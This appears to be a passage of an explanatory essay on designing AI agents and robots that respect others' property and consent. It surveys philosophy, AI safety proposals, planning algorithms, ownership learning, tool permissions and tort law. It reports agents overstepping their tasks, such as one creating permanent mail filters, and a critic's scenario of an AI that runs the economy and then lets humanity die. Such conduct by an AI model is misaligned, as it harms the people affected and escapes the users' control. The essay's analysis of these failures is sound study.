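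The softer rule has a rationale. If rights exist to stop people from being made worse off for others' benefit, full compensation achieves that. But compensation does not protect the neighbour's choice about the vase, and a right against net losses would also allow a robot to interfere with people for their own good. Defenders of consent as the line therefore have to argue that people have authority over their own affairs, not just an interest in avoiding losses. According to the Stanford entry, Nozick offers suggestive material for this claim but no compelling case.

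A side constraint specifies how a designer should treat the neighbour's claim once the robot knows that the neighbour has one, but it does not determine who owns what.

In *Are ethical asymmetries from property rights?*, Katja Grace guesses that the intuitions behind Nozick's view come from the mental equipment people have for upholding property rights. Many people think that you needn't save a stranger but mustn't kill one. Grace compares this to the ordinary rule that you needn't give me your bread but mustn't take mine, and the first does look like the second applied to lives.

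If our intuition that taking is worse than not giving came from property rules, it is poor evidence about which outcomes are good. Grace describes property as a way for people with different goals to share scarce resources without much conflict, and under such a system I may keep my bread however much good it would do you. This weakens the claim that constraints reflect something deep about persons. But a designer whose robot works among people with different goals may want that kind of system, whatever its standing in moral theory. The resemblance between the intuition and property rules also fits the opposite explanation, that the intuition is older and the rules grew out of it. Grace offers the idea as a guess and leaves its ethical implications open.

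### Boundaries that an observer can find

The AI researcher Andrew Critch recommends boundaries for a different reason. Observers can only infer people's preferences from their behavior, but Critch thinks they can often find a boundary by measuring how information flows. If he is right, a designer could specify people's boundaries to a robot without first working out what those people want.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines the boundary of a living system, a term that covers a cell, a person or a whole community. He divides the state of the world into four parts. The viscera, $V$, are the inside of the system. The passive boundary, $P$, is the part that the surroundings mostly control, such as a person's senses. The active boundary, $A$, is the part that the inside mostly controls, such as a person's actions. Everything else is the environment, $E$. In a perfect boundary, the environment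 affects the inside only through $P$, and the inside affects the environment only through $A$. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the inward leak, which he calls infiltration. In symbols, it is

$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\ I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\ E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

The function $I$ is conditional mutual information, which here measures how many bits of information the environment provides about the system's next state and action beyond what the system's present state, including its senses, already provides. "Agg" combines these values over time, for instance by averaging them. A matching formula measures leaks from the system into the environment.

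For example, treat the neighbour and their house as one system, and suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go in. If it rings the bell on heads and waits for an answer, the coin affects what happens inside only through the bell, so infiltration is zero. If it climbs through a window on heads without ringing, the state of the house at the next step shows how the coin landed, so infiltration at that step is one bit.

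Living things also open their boundaries on purpose. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. He uses "crossing" for both welcome and unwelcome cases, so the exchange is a crossing, but it is not a violation if each organism opens its boundary in accordance with its own decision rule. Opening a boundary in this way is the theory's nearest equivalent to consent.

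Critch's example of an electrician is closer to the work of an AI agent. You let an electrician affect your home, but only through the repairs you agreed to. An electrician would overstep by sneaking in to unplug your living-room heater, even if that prevented an electrical fault, or by rigging the thermostat to send messages to your mother from your email account. An electrician who overhears you discussing a television series and makes a joke also goes beyond the job, but you can laugh it off.

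Critch calls the general approach scoped consequentialism. The agent has a goal and a scope, and looks for effective ways to reach the goal within the scope. The scope can limit outcomes, how the agent works, and even which matters it thinks about. Critch suspects that combining goal and scope in one objective function is a mistake. Impact measures do something similar when they subtract a penalty from the task reward.

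The idea of a scope doesn't depend on the information theory. That matters because counting bits is a poor way to determine who owns something. The neighbour's vase is in the user's hallway, so it is inside the user's boundary and outside the neighbour's. The robot could smash it without affecting the inside of the neighbour's house. The vase is connected to the neighbour by a convention about ownership, which the robot would have to learn by some means other than measuring information.

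Critch's definition also misses deception. If a robot gets into a neighbour's house by pretending to have come about the gas, it acts through the neighbour's senses and own decision, so infiltration is still zero even though the consent is invalid. Even for bodies, the location of the boundary depends partly on which variables the modeller chooses, and a boundary drawn around a fixed region of space does not easily follow a grasshopper that might hop either way. The definition is most convincing for things that maintain themselves, such as cells and people, and less so for belongings.

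Critch argues that boundaries are easy to agree on as well as easy to observe, which matters because being easy to observe would not by itself make them the right place for the line. He expects very different groups of living things to tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, because each party can recognize them without sharing the others' tastes. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to prove. He cites a human precedent in the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics that makes respect for people's autonomy a condition of experimenting on them.

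### Safety without a full theory of value

Critch's work gave David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, hope of a shortcut to safety. In late 2022, Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* set out a plan for using a powerful AI to end the period of greatest danger from AI without causing a catastrophe in the process. The plan depends partly on the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", the idea that a short list of prohibitions could be enough for safety ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions).

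More exactly, davidad supposes that people have a model of the world that predicts how events will unfold under a given plan. The hypothesis is that some set of features of those predicted histories, each scoring zero or below, meets three conditions. People can understand the features, humanity is very likely to survive if all of them stay near zero, and keeping them there is feasible with technology within the reach of science. Violations of boundaries are davidad's leading candidate for the features.

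He compares this with protecting your hearing at a concert. You can be confident that your ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music. In the same way, designers might rule out disaster without settling what makes a life go well. The rule would cover only a small part of ethics. For example, a tumour grows inside the patient's own boundary, so davidad expects that a system built to preserve boundaries probably couldn't ensure that people don't die of cancer. It could protect them from violence and pandemics, which come from outside.

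Critics doubt that any finite list of prohibitions is enough. One imagines an AI that runs the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone dies, even though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. A defender replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft. This reply helps only if the AI made a promise, and it adds a theory of promising to a rule that was supposed to be simple.

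In discussing the plan, davidad describes a broader requirement that would also guarantee everyone enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. The AI then could not let people starve. But this guarantee entitles people to assistance, which a ban on unconsented interference does not, so adding it means accepting that boundaries alone are not sufficient.

It also matters whether the AI must respect boundaries itself or reduce the number of violations. In 2022 davidad proposed a "night watchman" AI whose goal would depend on how badly the worst-protected citizen's boundaries had been violated. Such a system might cross one person's boundary to prevent a worse violation of another's, which is the trade that Nozick ruled out. As a partial safeguard, the original plan would score the AI only on the effects of its own actions for an initial period, while it builds planetary-scale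 infrastructure.

D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) supports half of davidad's position by arguing that morality and safety are separate properties. An abusive chatbot used only by a few researchers in a test environment may be safe without being moral, and an AI could follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous. If so, designers can reasonably aim for safety before they have solved ethics. But D'Alessandro also argues that standard versions of deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and constraints, would not make an advanced AI especially safe. Designers would have to show that a particular list of prohibitions prevents catastrophe, rather than infer it from the list's moral appeal.

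Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't settle which side effects are impermissible, because it concerns the survival of humanity. A set of rules could keep everyone alive and still let robots wreck people's belongings. Dalrymple now calls the 2022 draft largely outdated and has replaced it with Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency.

### What law and custom already supply

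Human societies already have a list of prohibitions, so designers don't have to invent one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, some facts can't be verified, and drafting costs money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that, for similar reasons, mistakes in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

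Economists who study incomplete contracts see ownership as one way to handle situations a contract doesn't cover. Somebody must have the authority to decide what happens to an asset, and its owner has that authority. In the example of the two vases, an agent whose instructions didn't cover a vase would by default consider who owns it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a different lesson from the economics, which is that an AI might do better if its reward reflected the wider results of its work. For instance, an algorithm that tags photographs might also be rewarded for keeping the social network's users.

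Their main proposal is that machines should learn to predict what a community would punish. They want designers to give the robot a way to learn the norms around it, rather than program in one community's norms, because norms vary too much between communities. This differs from learning preferences, because a norm is a pattern in a group's behaviour, and no single person's wishes determine it.

Their own examples show why this is not quite an argument for ownership. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about broken vases, the worker should probably go straight through. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, perhaps the worker should not. The owner's consent plays no part in either judgement. Law and custom usually protect property, but they also limit property rights, so a robot that followed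 them would sometimes break a vase without permission.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, explicitly covers their dealings with third parties, while computer scientists' theory of software agents has not addressed such dealings. But the law disciplines human agents with financial and criminal penalties, which do not work on software. Designers can give AI agents the same duties to third parties, but they need something other than fear of punishment to make the agents fulfil them.

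The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values*, makes the boldest case for relying on law. If you had to retire to another country, he argues, you would look for people you liked, low prices, and protection from theft and violence, and you would care much less how the inhabitants answered surveys about their values. Hanson thinks we should choose future robots the same way. While their abilities are close to ours, we want them to be productive partners who settle disputes by law. Once they far surpass us, we mostly need them to respect our property rights. If they do, even a modest share of a vastly richer world should keep us comfortable.

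Hanson assumes that the law will still bind robots that no longer need us. Grace examines this assumption in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She argues that law works because a large group commits to siding with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit a majority without being caught, and potential recruits have reason to fear that they will be in the next minority to be robbed. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, so both might restrain a society of robots.

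The protection fails if one agent is stronger than everyone else combined, since that agent needs no allies. It also weakens if there is an obvious line between the strong and the weak, because the strong can then expect one another to join in against the weak. Grace therefore warns against separate legal systems for humans and machines. Hanson's conclusion is plausible for a world with many powerful robots of different kinds under a shared law, but not for a world with one dominant AI. He also assumes that humans will own enough to live on when robots take over the work.

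A more modest claim is that law is easier to pin down than values. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law partly because AI developers are not a representative sample of society and have no mandate to choose its values. The paper objects that legal systems conflict with one another, and that designers must still decide whether an AI should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats the choice of legal fields as a design decision, with property, tort, agency and criminal law among the options. It also warns that some legal concepts, such as intent, may not suit machines. Developers who turn to law therefore still make choices about values, but they start from rules that legislatures and courts have already debated in public.

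### Consent as the agent's own concern

Consent can make an action permissible under many different laws and customs. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) proposes that AI agents should reason about consent directly. In his example, Alice's agent is about to post a picture of her with some friends. Alice has agreed, but the picture also affects her friends' privacy, so the agent should get their consent too. Singh generalizes this into the ideal that everyone an action adversely affects, or might, must consent to it.

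Singh complains that computing has mostly reduced consent to "notice and choice". A website discloses what it will do with your data, you click "accept", and the company treats the matter as closed. People accept because the terms are complicated and not negotiable, and they can't foresee how someone will combine their data later. Singh sets a higher standard. Besides meeting the usual conditions of knowledge, competence and free choice, the person must communicate consent visibly and be paying attention, and the party asking must neither mislead them nor have power over them. An agent that buried its request in a long list of routine approvals would probably fail the attention condition.

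Singh also describes the risk of inferring consent too easily. The philosopher John Locke held that governments need the consent of the governed, but also that people consent tacitly by living in a country. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes the requirement empty, because people who refuse are governed in the same way as people who agree. A robot would make the same mistake if it assumed that everyone in a building had agreed to whatever it did there.

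In legal disputes, people usually argue about consent in court, after the act. An agent has to decide before it acts whether it needs consent, whose, and whether it has it. Singh presents this as a research agenda and does not offer a working system.

Singh's general rule is broader than the forum beginner's in one respect and narrower in another. If a user's shopping agent buys the last concert ticket, it adversely affects the next person in the queue, but hardly anyone thinks it needs permission from that person, who had no right to the ticket. If the robot borrows the neighbour's vase for an hour and returns it unharmed, it may have adversely affected nobody, so Singh's rule might not require the neighbour's consent. Ownership handles both cases more naturally, because the agent can identify whose permission it needs before anyone has measured a loss.

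## How permission-based agents are designed

A permission-based agent needs a record of what it may change and a default rule for anything not in the record. Some research designs let the agent change only what the user has permitted, while others let it change anything that no owner has claimed. Companies that sell agents combine the two approaches and add written rules of conduct and limits on software access.

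### Planning with permitted changes

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot whose user wants it to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. (This is Satinder Singh, not the Singh who proposed that agents reason about consent.) The quickest path crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would make dirty. Other paths require opening a door or pushing aside boxes that may hold something fragile. The user knows what is in the boxes but has told the robot only about the switch.

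Zhang and colleagues describe each state of the world as a list of features, such as whether the carpet is clean, whether a door is open and where a box is. The robot may change the "free" features, which include its position and the state of a switch, but must not change the "locked" ones. The remaining features are "unknown", and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

A planner can turn this policy into a constraint. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times, discounted as usual, that the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The planner solves

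$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{changed}}$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, and $S_{\text{changed}}$ contains every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The planner also requires $x$ to describe movements the robot can actually make. The solution is the best plan that never enters a forbidden state. As with Nozick's side constraints, no amount of reward justifies an exception.

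### Choosing what to ask

A robot that never touches an unknown feature may take an unreasonably long route. It could ask about every feature, but Zhang and colleagues think this would be "unbearably tedious to the user". They let the robot ask once, about at most $k$ features, and look for the most useful question.

The robot begins by discarding features that could never matter. It plans as if the user had permitted everything and notes which unknown features the best route would change. It then plans again with some of those features off limits, notes what the next route would change, and carries on until nothing new turns up. The method is easier to follow with some invented step counts:

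| Route to the switch | Unknown features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 5 |
| Past box 1, through the door | box 1, door | 8 |
| Past box 2, through the door | box 2, door | 9 |
| Around both boxes, through the door | door | 12 |
| The long way round | none | 20 |

Suppose the building also has a third box and an outside door. No best route involves them, whatever the user answers, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. In the original example, the user might rule out any of 16 combinations of the four relevant features, and a shortcut lets the robot skip planning for 11 of them.

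To choose among the relevant features, the robot works out how much it could lose by asking the wrong question. Let $q$ be the set of features it asks about and $C$ the set of unknown features that the user would in fact let it change. After the answer, the robot may change the free features and any that are in both $q$ and $C$. If $u(q, C)$ is the value of its best plan under those permissions, the worst-case regret of asking $q$ is

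$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\, C}\ \big[\, u(q', C) - u(q, C) \,\big]$$

where $q'$ is any other question of the same size. The robot asks the $q$ with the smallest worst-case regret, which Zhang and colleagues call the minimax-regret query. It needs no estimate of how likely each answer is.

Suppose that the robot wants to take as few steps as possible and may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the user refuses but would have allowed the door. The robot then walks 20 steps instead of the 12 it would have walked had it asked about the door, so the regret is 8. If it asks about the door, the user might refuse but would have allowed the carpet, and the robot walks 20 steps instead of 5, a regret of 15. Asking about either box could also lead to a regret of 15, so the robot should ask about the carpet.

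If the robot can ask about two features, the best pair is the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the user allows changes to the door but not the carpet, and would also have let the robot move box 1. The robot then walks 12 steps instead of 8, a regret of 4. Asking about the carpet and a box has a worst-case regret of 12, because permission to move a box is useless if the door must stay shut.

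A simpler method is to ask about whatever the most attractive plan would change. In slides about the work, Zhang and colleagues give an example with three carpets in which asking about one pair has a worst-case regret of 10 and asking about another has a worst-case regret of 1. A two-stage route would produce these numbers. In the first stage, the robot crosses carpet A at no cost or goes around it at a cost of 1. In the second, it crosses carpet B at no cost, crosses carpet C at a cost of 10, or takes the bare floor at a cost of 20. The most attractive plan crosses A and B, so the simpler method asks about those two. If the user refuses B but would have allowed C, the robot takes the bare floor and loses 10. If it asks about B and C instead, it can lose at most 1, by going around A.

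Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 randomly generated rooms. Each was a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, and the robot didn't know whether it could walk on any of them. Crossing a carpeted square carried no penalty, while crossing a bare one carried a random penalty of up to 1, so the robot did better by walking on carpet. One bare path along the edge was always available. The algorithm found a minimax-regret query every time and was faster than searching every possible question. A greedy method that adds carpets to the question step by step did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few. The gap between the two methods was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

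The permissions in these tests were all or nothing, but Zhang and colleagues also consider finer ones. A user might let the robot move a box a short distance, or leave interior doors open as long as the outside door stays shut. A door can also be "revertible", meaning the robot may open it but must close it before finishing. These conditions set simple limits on what the user permits, but each one adds combinations for the planner to check and questions for the user to answer.

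### When no plan is safe yet

If there is no long way round, the robot has no safe plan to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has either found a safe plan or proved that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely. It aims to ask as few questions as possible on average, so this version does need a probability that each feature is free.

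Suppose that two routes lead to the switch. Both go through the same door, after which one crosses a rug and the other requires moving a box. The probability that the user will allow the change is 0.5 for the door and 0.6 for the rug and for the box. It may seem natural to begin with the rug, as part of the plan most likely to succeed. But if the user then refuses the door, the first question was wasted. Starting with the rug takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes

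$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4 \times 1) = 1.7$$

because half the time the user refuses the door and the robot can stop. Otherwise it asks about the rug, and needs to ask about the box only if the user refuses the rug.

Computing the best order exactly takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation. The robot keeps one list of possible plans and another of obstacles, meaning the smallest sets of features that would block every plan if the user refused them all. In the example, the plans need the door and the rug, or the door and the box. One obstacle is the door alone, and the other is the rug together with the box. A refusal eliminates every plan that needs the feature, while a permission removes every obstacle that includes it. The robot gives each feature the score

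$$P(\text{free}) \times \text{share of obstacles removed} \;+\; P(\text{locked}) \times \text{share of plans eliminated}$$

The door scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, while the rug and the box each score $0.6 \times \tfrac12 + 0.4 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$, so the robot starts with the door.

This score can pick a poor first question. If the door is 90 percent likely to be free but the rug and the box only 10 percent, the score puts the door first, and the robot asks 2.71 questions on average. If the robot starts with the rug, it asks 2.09 on average, because it can usually prove after two refusals that no safe plan exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a slower method that estimates how many questions will remain after each answer. In tests with 10 to 14 carpets and five random walls, both methods asked almost as few questions as the best possible order, and the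 slower method came closer. With 14 carpets, computing the best order took about 41 seconds per question.

### Whitelists of permitted changes

The free features amount to a whitelist, a list of changes an agent may make. Another kind of whitelist names permitted transitions, such as "dirty plate to clean plate" or "broken vase to mended vase". Because transitions have a direction, this kind can allow a robot to mend a vase without also allowing it to smash one, whereas marking the vase's condition as free would allow both.

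Designers also differ on what should happen when a change is not on the list. The planner that Zhang and colleagues describe rules out any plan that makes such a change, and the robot stops if no other plan exists. Another design subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each unlisted change, as impact measures do. The agent can then act even when every plan makes an unlisted change, but a large enough reward will again lead it to smash the neighbour's vase.

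Both kinds of whitelist can give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. The planner's constraint rules out states in which an unknown feature has changed, whoever changed it. In the sushi example, the diner would put the world into a forbidden state by eating, unless the user had listed that change as acceptable, so the robot would have a reason to take the dish away. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only the robot changes anything, which is rarely true in a house with people in it. Counting only changes that would not have happened without the agent might fix the problem, but it would bring back the difficulties of choosing a baseline.

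A whitelist also doesn't record who owns each object. An entry that lets the robot throw out vases applies to both the user's vase and the neighbour's. The planner can treat the two vases as separate features, but it asks the same user about both and takes the answer as final. If the user says that the neighbour's vase is free to change, the robot is allowed to break it. Zhang and colleagues mention a robot that answers to several users only as future work.

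### Learning who owns what

A robot can instead learn which things belong to whom. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati built such a system and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot (*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, 2018). They wanted a trash-collecting robot to discard an empty soda can but keep a cherished photograph, without needing a list of permissions for every object.

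The system stores ownership as a graph that links objects to people, and each link has a probability that the person owns the object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because two people may own it together. The system stores rules about ownership separately, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot must not throw away anything that anyone owns. It also keeps permissions for particular objects, so it can handle all of Blake's possessions except a favourite pencil.

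The robot is often unsure who owns something, so its rules apply with a matching degree of certainty. Suppose it finds a wallet and is 75 percent sure that it belongs to Alexis, the only person the robot knows about. The rule against discarding owned things then has a value of 0.75 for the wallet. If this value is above a threshold set by the user, the robot leaves the wallet alone. Otherwise, it throws the wallet away. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot therefore discards a wallet that probably belongs to someone. The threshold doesn't depend on what is at stake, so a wallet gets no more protection than a pen that is equally likely to have an owner.

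People often teach a robot several things at once. When someone tells a robot holding a mug, "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that Casey owns the mug, that it shouldn't pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Tan and colleagues designed a system that learns from each kind of information. If people forbid an action on several objects, the system infers a rule from a condition that those objects share and permitted objects lack. If a person states a rule, the system narrows it where it conflicts with earlier examples, since someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, but rarely means everyone's stuff.

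The system can also reason backwards from a prohibition to an owner. It uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{owned by } A \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned by } A)\; P(\text{owned by } A)}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

For instance, suppose the only rule is that the robot must not discard owned things, and that Alexis and Casey each have a 0.4 probability of owning a mug, independently of each other. The probability that at least one of them owns it is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.64$. If someone then forbids the robot to throw the mug away, the probability that Casey owns it rises to $0.4 / 0.64$, about 0.63. But if the robot also has a rule against discarding red things, and the mug is certainly red, the prohibition applies whether or not anyone owns the mug, so the probability that Casey owns it stays at 0.4.

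A surprising prohibition might mean that the object has an owner or that the rules are wrong. The system uses a rough test to decide which. If more than 10 percent of the permissions people have given conflict with its rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and changes its estimate of who owns the object.

Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulations with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn that it was not allowed to throw away owned blocks, pick up one particular person's blocks or collect red ones. The table gives the percentage of permissions that its learned rules predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials.

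| What the robot knew about owners | Permissions given for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain knowledge | 99.5 | 94.5 | 78.7 |
| 40 to 80 percent certainty | 88.9 | 84.2 | 76.1 |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3. With few examples, the tested robot often predicted permissions correctly using a rule quite different from the real one, so some of its success might not carry over to new objects.

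In a separate test, the robot guessed the owners of half the blocks after learning who owned the rest. It used each block's position, its colour and who had last handled it, and was about 90 percent accurate. This was fairly easy because the simulation placed each person's blocks close together. In a real house, the neighbour's vase stands in the user's hallway among the user's things, so the robot would infer the wrong owner from the same clues.

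The robot also had to clear away all 20 blocks while learning the rules from corrections. It made about 6.3 mistakes both when throwing blocks away and when collecting them, compared with 15 and 8.75, respectively, for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. Mistakes included wrongly leaving a block alone and wrongly trying to move one.

Tan and colleagues staged three scenes with the real robot, Baxter. In the first, Baxter began to throw away a red object, and a user stopped it by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" It finished clearing the table without touching the other red objects, which it correctly inferred belonged to the same person. In the second, another person told Baxter to discard one of the first person's objects. It refused, but threw the object away when the second person claimed to be its only owner. In the third, Baxter learned from a few examples that it must not pick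 up owned objects.

An ownership rule should produce this refusal, but the robot accepted a claim of ownership without evidence, so anyone could get around the rule by lying. The stored permissions have a similar weakness because each records an action and an object, but not who gave the permission or whether that person had the right to give it. The system also doesn't represent borrowing, so Baxter could not take into account that the neighbour had lent the vase to the user for a week.

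Tan and colleagues also chose, "for simplicity and practicality", to write only rules that forbid actions, so the robot may do anything that its rules and stored permissions don't rule out.

### Tool permissions and least privilege

When an agent works through software, designers can enforce its permissions outside the agent. Under least privilege, a principle of computer security, each program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts email might be able to read and label messages but not delete them. If it tries to delete one, the software blocks the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions two such guards: Progent, which limits each tool call to the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

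Least privilege would have stopped the agent in *ClawsBench* that created permanent filters during a one-time clean-up, if someone had recognized that the job did not require filters. It would have helped less with the agent that locked down sensitive files and also revoked public access to a blog draft. That task required permission to change who could see files, and the same permission covered the draft. Access controls usually apply to kinds of action and groups of files, while a user's consent may depend on the purpose of the action.

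Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets a tool's provider label it as, for example, read-only or destructive. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the protocol treats these labels as advice, and a survey of 98,291 tools found that the labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does. The paper sorts tools into four types. "Pure" tools only calculate, "read" tools look something up, "write" tools make changes that someone can correct later, and "destructive" tools make changes that nobody can undo. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. The agent must read the current data before a write, and it must propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it.

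These permission rules are easy to check automatically but harder to teach to a model. Small models trained to ask for confirmation did so with familiar tools, but much less often with tools they had not seen before. A guard outside the model avoids this problem if somebody has labelled the new tools correctly.

Companies have begun to sell permission-based agents to ordinary users. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that run all the time, each with its own computer and access to the apps its user connects. The user sets goals, defines what the agent may do on its own, and can write custom rules. A separate check runs before the agent acts.

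### What developers write down

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Its core is a "chain of command" that settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the chain also covers vague instructions, especially for agents that must fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors.

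The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the principle "Control and communicate side effects" moved from the root level, which is reserved for OpenAI's own rules, to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports the view of Claude Opus, another company's model, that it makes no practical difference.

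A user-level rule makes sense for side effects on the user's own files. It is harder to defend for side effects on a neighbour, because the user cannot waive the neighbour's claims. Other rules still limit what a user can authorize. Mowshowitz reports that the root-level rules now put more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information or breaking the law. The neighbour's vase would therefore probably be protected by the rule about breaking the law rather than the rule about side effects.

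Two other additions close possible loopholes. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. It also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

The new Spec draws a distinction close to the legal one between actual and hypothetical consent. A model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, and may help the user think it over. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

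Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which puts more weight on character and virtue. A well-chosen disposition may help in cases that the writers of a rule didn't foresee, but it is harder for an outsider to check. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals, and Anthropic undertakes to report the differences. An agent may therefore break a written rule because its training went badly, but it can't delete mail if it was never given a tool for doing so.

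### Forbidden unless permitted, or permitted unless owned

The planner that Zhang and colleagues designed leaves a thing alone until the user permits a change, whereas the robot that Tan and colleagues built acts until it has enough evidence of a prohibition. If the wallet is 75 percent likely to be Alexis's, the planner leaves it where it is or asks about it. The robot throws it away if its threshold is 0.8, and learns from the correction only if someone is there to object. This is a reasonable way to learn about coloured blocks, which can be put back on the table after a mistake, but a poor one when the trash is incinerated and the mistake can't be undone.

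A cautious robot clearing up after a party would have to ask about every napkin and bottle top unless the user had thought to list them. The ownership robot can discard dirty paper plates at once because it has learned that they are unlikely to belong to anyone. One compromise is to use the probability of ownership to decide when to ask. If throwing away someone's property causes a loss of $L$, and the time and annoyance of a question amount to $c$, asking is worthwhile when the probability of ownership multiplied by $L$ is greater than $c$. If $c$ is 1, the robot should ask about a wallet worth 100 that has a 75 percent chance of belonging to someone, but not about a napkin worth 0.01, even if it certainly belongs to someone. This makes the decision to ask depend on the size of the loss, although the rule was supposed to rest on ownership and consent.

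The two designs also differ in whose permission counts. When the user orders the robot to discard the neighbour's vase, the planner obeys because the user has permitted the change, whereas the ownership robot refuses if it believes the vase belongs to the neighbour. A cautious default protects the neighbour only if the robot also has a record of who owns what, so that it asks the right person.

Even the strict default protects only the features that the designers have represented. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot receives a list of features that both it and the user understand. If the list includes the carpet, the boxes and the doors but no vase, breaking the vase changes no locked or unknown feature, so the planner will not steer the robot around it.

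## The case for tort law's idea of harm

If a robot's designers forget to list the neighbour's vase and the robot breaks it, the neighbour can still sue. Judges don't need a list of protected objects, because tort law consists mostly of general standards that they apply to particular events afterwards. This is one reason some people would rather judge an agent's side effects by tort law than by an impact formula or a register of permissions. Courts have spent centuries deciding which side effects of ordinary life, from cooking smells to drifting barges, people must put up with and which somebody must stop or pay for.

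Tort law also considers both permission and harm. A landowner can win a claim for trespass without showing any damage, but a claim for negligence fails without it. Consent usually defeats both claims. In an emergency, a person may use someone else's property without consent, though they may have to pay for any damage they cause.

### Trespass, with and without damage

Trespass to land means entering it without the owner's permission or some other legal justification. *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc*, a 1997 Wisconsin Supreme Court opinion published on FindLaw, describes a delivery problem much like the robot's. Steenberg Homes had to deliver a mobile home to a buyer's plot. The private road there had a sharp bend and up to seven feet of snow on it, and the easy route crossed a field belonging to Harvey and Lois Jacque. The company asked several times to use the field, and the Jacques always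 refused. On the day of the delivery, the assistant manager asked how much money they wanted, and Mr. Jacque replied that it was not a question of money. The crew cut a path through the snow and hauled the home across the field anyway.

Nobody proved any damage to the field. The jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages, which recognize that someone has violated a right, and $100,000 in punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer. The trial judge struck out the $100,000 because state courts did not normally allow punitive damages on top of a nominal award, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court restored it. The judges held that the Jacques had suffered an actual harm by losing their right to keep others out, even though nobody could measure the loss in dollars.

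The judges also considered whether the company would trespass again. A sheriff's officer had given the assistant manager a $30 citation. If crossing the field cost only that and a dollar in damages, the company might conclude that trespassing was more profitable than obeying the law. Impact penalties have the same weakness, because if the penalty is too small, an agent can gain more by causing a side effect than by avoiding it.

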